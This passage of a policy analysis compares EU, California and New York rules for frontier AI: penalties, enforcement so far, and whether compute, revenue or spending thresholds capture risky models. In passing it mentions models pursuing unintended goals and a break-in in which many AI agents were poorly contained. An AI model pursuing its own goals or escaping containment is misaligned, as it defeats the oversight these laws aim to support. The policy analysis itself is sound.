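The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model, which could cost a large company more than the fine. If the company in the example earned a fifth of its turnover from this model in the EU, withdrawing it there for three months would cost about $1 billion in sales.

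The state penalties look small next to the value of an early release. Suppose the company skips a promised week of tests and gains $50 million by launching sooner. It would still be $49 million better off after paying SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. In the EU, a $600 million fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of paying it was more than 1 in 12. That chance depends on whether an auditor, official or employee would notice the skipped tests.

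The state total could rise if the company committed several violations. If it also claimed to have run the tests, it would have violated its own framework and made a false statement, and the maximum penalty in California would be $2 million. Doing the same with ten models could raise the maximum to $20 million. Neither state's law explains how to count violations, so a court might treat one policy decision that affected ten models as a single violation.

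Industry groups, by contrast, told California's legislature that a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could sue. But $1 million is the maximum, and the amount must depend on the severity of the violation, so a late form should bring a much smaller fine. The legislature had already cut the maximum from $10 million. A right to correct mistakes would suit a missing web link better than a missing safety test, because a developer can't run a pre-release test after the release.

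In both California and New York, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so neither law sets a fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks its lighter duties. California could try to enforce those duties through its unfair competition law, which allows the state to sue over unlawful business practices. Employees of a smaller developer can also sue it for retaliation under SB 53's whistleblower rules, the only part of that law with an express remedy against smaller developers.

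### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public yet, and California's Attorney General does not seem to have announced a decision on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. The state's November suit against OpenAI relies on general law, so the state does not have to prove that the company broke its framework or failed to file a required report. More evidence should come from annual reports that two state offices must produce from 1 January 2027. The Attorney General will report on employees' disclosures, and the Office of Emergency Services will report on safety incidents. Both reports will be anonymised, so they may show how many problems the state reviewed without identifying the companies. RAISE penalties cannot begin until that act takes effect, also on 1 January 2027.

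The EU has gone further, but only as far as asking questions. According to Financial Express, Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about recent security incidents before making the incidents public. The officials had not decided whether to follow up formally.

The AI Office first used its new powers in August, when it sent companies requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is less likely because that was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies.

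One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies may decline a simple request under the part of the Act on AI systems, but Article 91 lets the Commission require information from model providers. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so receiving one does not mean that the Commission suspects a company of mismanaging its risks. The companies without a training-data summary are in a weaker position, because anyone can see that the document is missing.

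## Whether one line finds the models that carry the risk

Audits and penalties apply only to developers that meet a threshold. If dangerous models fall below the thresholds, stricter enforcement won't cover them. The design therefore depends on how well compute, cost and revenue indicate which models are risky.

### The case for training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) extend the correlation between compute and ability to risk, because a more capable model can do more harm if somebody misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Each of these relationships is loose. For example, an ability can appear suddenly while a model's prediction error falls smoothly, and the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. They therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

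They still consider training compute the best entry test available, because better proxies are harder to measure early. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer using the same methods can't cut training compute without making the model worse, but might lower the model's score on one benchmark without losing much real ability. Cloud companies can confirm how much computing power a customer used without seeing the model or its training data.

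If a law covered only models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to investigate their models, since a worrying result would trigger the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, even though they reject compute thresholds.

The historical record also supports a compute threshold. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. This is a good reason to watch those models, but it does not show that the dangers will stay confined to them.

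Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be only an "initial filter". In their view, a crude measure should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. The choice of safeguards should then depend on the test results. A few precautions could apply from the start, provided the company could drop them if they proved unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute total should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

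SB 53 fits this principle well, because it mostly requires companies that cross the threshold to produce documents and reports. SB 1047 fits it less well, because it would have required a shutdown capability and an annual audit for every covered model, even one that looked harmless in tests.

### Hooker's critique and the governor's veto

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) objects that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. She also notes that some harms linked to scale, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, occur far below both thresholds. That evidence has little bearing on SB 53, which concerns mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, but it shows that risk in general does not start at 10^26.

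Sara Hooker's main evidence against relying on compute thresholds is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. However, these comparisons use parameter counts, and a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on more data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while one with 176 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens takes about 5.3 × 10^23.

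Hooker argues more convincingly that better data and training methods reduce the compute a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler accept this, but they disagree with her about whether a crude filter is still worth having, and they say her critique lacks nuance about what the thresholds are for.

Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, or more dangerous, and that a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

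The veto message objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. That objection is weak for the harms the bill addressed, because somebody who wants help making a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot at home. The objection that smaller models may be just as dangerous is better, though the message gave no example of one.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. Its lighter duties largely address his complaint about stringent standards for basic functions, but his concern about false security still applies because SB 53 also leaves out small models and gives officials no power to add them.

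### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. It cannot rule out that another 22 did too. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). The newest models on the list date from around mid-2025, so the number at the end of 2026 is almost certainly higher.

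These estimates are rough. Epoch AI rates only 9 of the 33 as high-precision. For many closed models, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, and an average error could put the true figure at 1.4 × 10^26, so people outside OpenAI can't tell from the estimate whether the model crossed the American threshold.

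The list partly supports the claim that compute thresholds spare small firms. Its 33 models come from 12 developers, including Google, Meta, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. But it also includes the start-ups Inflection and Mistral, each with a model barely above 10^25. Three of the listed models, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, are video generators. A video generator could help spread disinformation but is unlikely to give step-by-step help with a weapon, so a threshold based on compute alone can also cover models that pose little of the risk the laws are mainly meant to reduce.

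Two forecasts from 2025 suggest that the totals will grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that all computing power used for AI would grow by a median of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and they divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

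| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario where investment stalls to one where it booms. Neither forecast counts regulated models. Some of the models will be available only in China, for example, and Epoch AI counts several products built on one training run as a single model. Companies that modify other people's models could raise the number of regulated models.

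The growth is a bigger problem for regulators than for most developers. If ten companies trained the 81 models, each would have about eight and would cover them all with one safety framework. But providers that follow the Code of Practice would send the EU's AI Office a separate report on each model. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates the number of models may fail to build enough capacity to apply its rules.

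### Capable models below the thresholds

Unnecessary paperwork is a smaller failure than missing a dangerous model, and several developments make a miss more likely.

A company's newest flagship can take less compute to train than one of its older models. In September 2025, Epoch AI researchers concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year. If a flagship like GPT-5 took fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not require its developer to publish a transparency report on it, even if an older and weaker model had made the company a large frontier developer.

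Smaller reasoning models have also caught up quickly with larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, which would put it below the EU's threshold as well.

Reasoning models gain much of their ability from inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. No threshold in the four laws counts it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference compute could make a model below a training threshold as capable as models above it. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 1% of independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked needs only one success.

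A model may stop improving long before it has used all the extra inference compute, and repeated attempts help less when nobody can easily check the answer. Counting inference compute toward a legal threshold would also be awkward, because the total would depend on how customers used the model, so a developer could not know it before training.

Reinforcement learning is easier to count, and SB 53 and the EU's guidelines both include it. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that it made up 10% to 20%, so the lawmakers' broader definition has proved the better choice. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that reliance on ever larger pre-training runs was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will continue. Counting every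 stage deals with part of that problem, but if reinforcement learning adds more ability per operation than pre-training, two models with the same total could still differ greatly in ability.

#### What falling compute needs do to a fixed threshold

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. What took 10^26 operations would then take, two years later:

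10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

The new model would be just above the EU threshold and at about a ninth of the American one. After another year, reaching the same capability would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. At a constant $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the earlier cost example, the training cost would fall from $139 million to about $15 million in two years.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the real rate is hard to measure because it differs between tasks. At a twofold rate, the compute needed would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 in a little over three years.

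Developers can match a model just above the threshold with less compute than the threshold much sooner. At the threefold rate, a capability that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations would need fewer than 10^26 after about four and a half months. A competitor could then train an equally capable model without becoming a frontier developer in California or New York.

Publicly released weights make this worse. The best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. The developer of a closed model can filter a dangerous ability, but the filter protects the public only until somebody releases an open model with the same ability, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. If the open model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, neither state's frontier law would require its developer to assess the danger.

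A fixed threshold can still provide an early warning. If the first model that helps novices make a pathogen is very large and its developer is a large enough company, SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of its risk assessment. Governments could use the following months to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The warning helps only if the summary is honest and specific and officials act on it.

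### The same duties for every model above the line

Legislators could stop treating all models above a threshold the same by adding higher thresholds at 10^27 and 10^28, each with heavier duties, much as American financial rules vary with the size of the institution. But this would attach more serious consequences to the same crude measure. A large video generator could trigger heavier duties than a smaller reasoning model that is much better at hacking.

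Heim and Koessler propose a second stage based on capability tests. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all include such a stage, but they let developers design it. Suppose one large developer uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model, and another uses 5 × 10^27 to train a model that can carry out whole cyberattacks. SB 53 could hold the first developer to more precautions than the second if the first wrote a stricter framework.

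The EU is better placed to correct that result because the AI Office can challenge the capability tiers a company has chosen, whereas SB 53 gives California officials no power to do so.

### Whether companies stay below the thresholds on purpose

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies one more reason to use less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to interpret unclear rules for counting compute so that their models stay just below the threshold, which could lead regulators to conduct expensive audits of training runs. Heim and Koessler are less worried, because a company that cuts compute without improving its methods ends up with a weaker model. These are all predictions based on companies' incentives.

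Laws in other fields provide firmer evidence that companies respond to thresholds. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, economists have found an unusually large number of firms with 49. A similar cluster of models just under 10^26 operations would suggest avoidance, but current estimates are too imprecise for outsiders to detect one. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so if a model's estimate is 9 × 10^25, the true total could be anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

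A smaller training run does not show a company's motive either. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, and smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of users. Chinese companies economise on computing power because American export controls limit their supply of chips. Internal records, such as a message in which managers shorten a training run to avoid a filing, would be better evidence. A regulator could demand these records, but an outsider would need a leak or a lawsuit to see them.

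The leading companies probably have little incentive to avoid SB 53. They already publish system cards and safety frameworks, and the maximum penalty is small compared with the value of a better model. The EU's duties are more expensive, so avoidance is more plausible near the 10^25 threshold, especially for a start-up with one model close to it.

Changing the corporate structure is harder than changing the training run. Moving a model into a subsidiary doesn't help, because affiliates' revenue counts. Splitting the training between independent companies might work better, but few developers would want to share a valuable model with a company they don't control.

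### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on features of the company. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They chose the figure as an illustration, and say a law could use spending on compute instead.

They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a skilled autonomous agent with little knowledge of biology and a weaker model with a lot of it, and the two could be dangerous together. Many small models could also be dangerous in combination, even if none of them took much compute to train.

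They compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, whereas a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The Hugging Face break-in fits this comparison. The danger came partly from how many agents worked together and how poorly the company contained them, and training compute doesn't measure either of those things.

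A company threshold should also need revising less often, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. It would cover a company's small models as well as its large ones, including a flagship trained with less compute than its predecessor.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act go part of the way. Their frameworks have to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights, which are features of the company. But the company must first have trained a frontier model, and the threshold for the heavier duties is revenue, which measures sales and not research. The two tests can give opposite results:

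| Hypothetical company with one frontier model | Revenue above $500 million | AI research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $50 million in sales that spends $3 billion of investors' money on research | No | Yes |
| Retailer with $600 million in sales that spends $200 million on AI | Yes | No |

Research spending identifies the more likely source of danger in both cases, but revenue is easier to check. The sample text counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. A company could argue that much of its budget went to narrower products, so disputes would be about how to classify expenses instead of how to count operations.

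The cost threshold in SB 1047 was a weaker measure of a company's size because it was based on only one training run. It was also harder to meet than the compute threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, on what they called a rather optimistic assumption about chip prices. On that estimate, the $100 million threshold would already have determined which models were covered.

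#### A small company with a dangerous model

Any threshold for company size leaves out small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this an advantage because start-ups avoid paperwork and officials can concentrate on the five to ten American companies at the frontier. Their reasoning assumes that the serious dangers arise at those companies. A compute threshold rests on the same assumption, which becomes weaker as training requires less compute. If a company could train a once-leading model for $15 million, it would be spending less than 2% of the $1 billion threshold in the sample text.

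Suppose a company with 40 employees uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model that designs proteins for viruses. The company has too little revenue to count as large, and its model is below both compute thresholds. Lowering those thresholds would not bring the model under the laws, because it is a narrow biology model, while SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover only foundation models and Chapter V covers only general-purpose ones. This is close to the specialised model Newsom had in mind in his veto message.

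A separate threshold for biological models could cover the company. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A threshold that low would also cover some university laboratories, so its duties would need to be light, perhaps a notice to the government and a short risk assessment.

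### How governments can move the thresholds

There are good reasons to lower a compute threshold and good reasons to raise it. If efficiency triples each year, a government would have to divide its threshold by three annually to keep covering the same capabilities. To cover only models near the frontier, it would instead have to multiply the threshold by about four each year, the rate at which Heim and Koessler say training compute has grown. After two years, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would be 1.1 × 10^24 under the first policy and 1.6 × 10^26 under the second, a 144-fold difference.

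Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, along with a risk index that combines several measures. Kumar and Manning tested a similar idea, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models would cross it each year from 2025 to 2028, a steady number that a regulator could plan for.

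Relative thresholds have their own drawbacks. If the largest run's compute grew fourfold a year, a model trained with 30% of that compute would be at only 7.5% of the largest run a year later, and would leave the category without becoming any safer. Companies would also find it harder to plan, because whether a model was covered would depend on what rivals had trained.

| Measure | Who can change the compute threshold | Position in December 2026 |
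|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | On the Commission's list for review in 2026; no change apparent |
| SB 53 | The legislature, with annual advice from the Department of Technology | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| Amended RAISE | The legislature | Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 1047 | A state agency, by regulation | Vetoed |

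The European Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which changes a limited part of an EU law without a full legislative process. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, but it set aside criteria for systemic risk, among other items, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

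That order of priorities could cause problems. If the Commission raised the threshold, it would have to rely more on designating smaller models individually, and clearer criteria would make that easier.

The law firm Pinsent Masons gives reasons for moving the EU threshold either way. Raising it would reduce the number of models presumed to have systemic risk and suit the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital rules. Lowering it would reflect the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in training capable models cheaply. DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, a third of the EU threshold.

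In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments were urging an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 called adaptability "critical", yet SB 53, which he later signed, is harder to adapt. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which models also had to exceed. At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so lowering the compute threshold to that level would have brought in almost no additional models.

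Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the threshold. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so if the legislature acted on the first recommendations during 2027, a new threshold would normally apply from January 2028. By then SB 53 would have been in effect for two years. In the threefold example, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 over that time. New York's threshold is also set by statute, so changing it would presumably require a new act.
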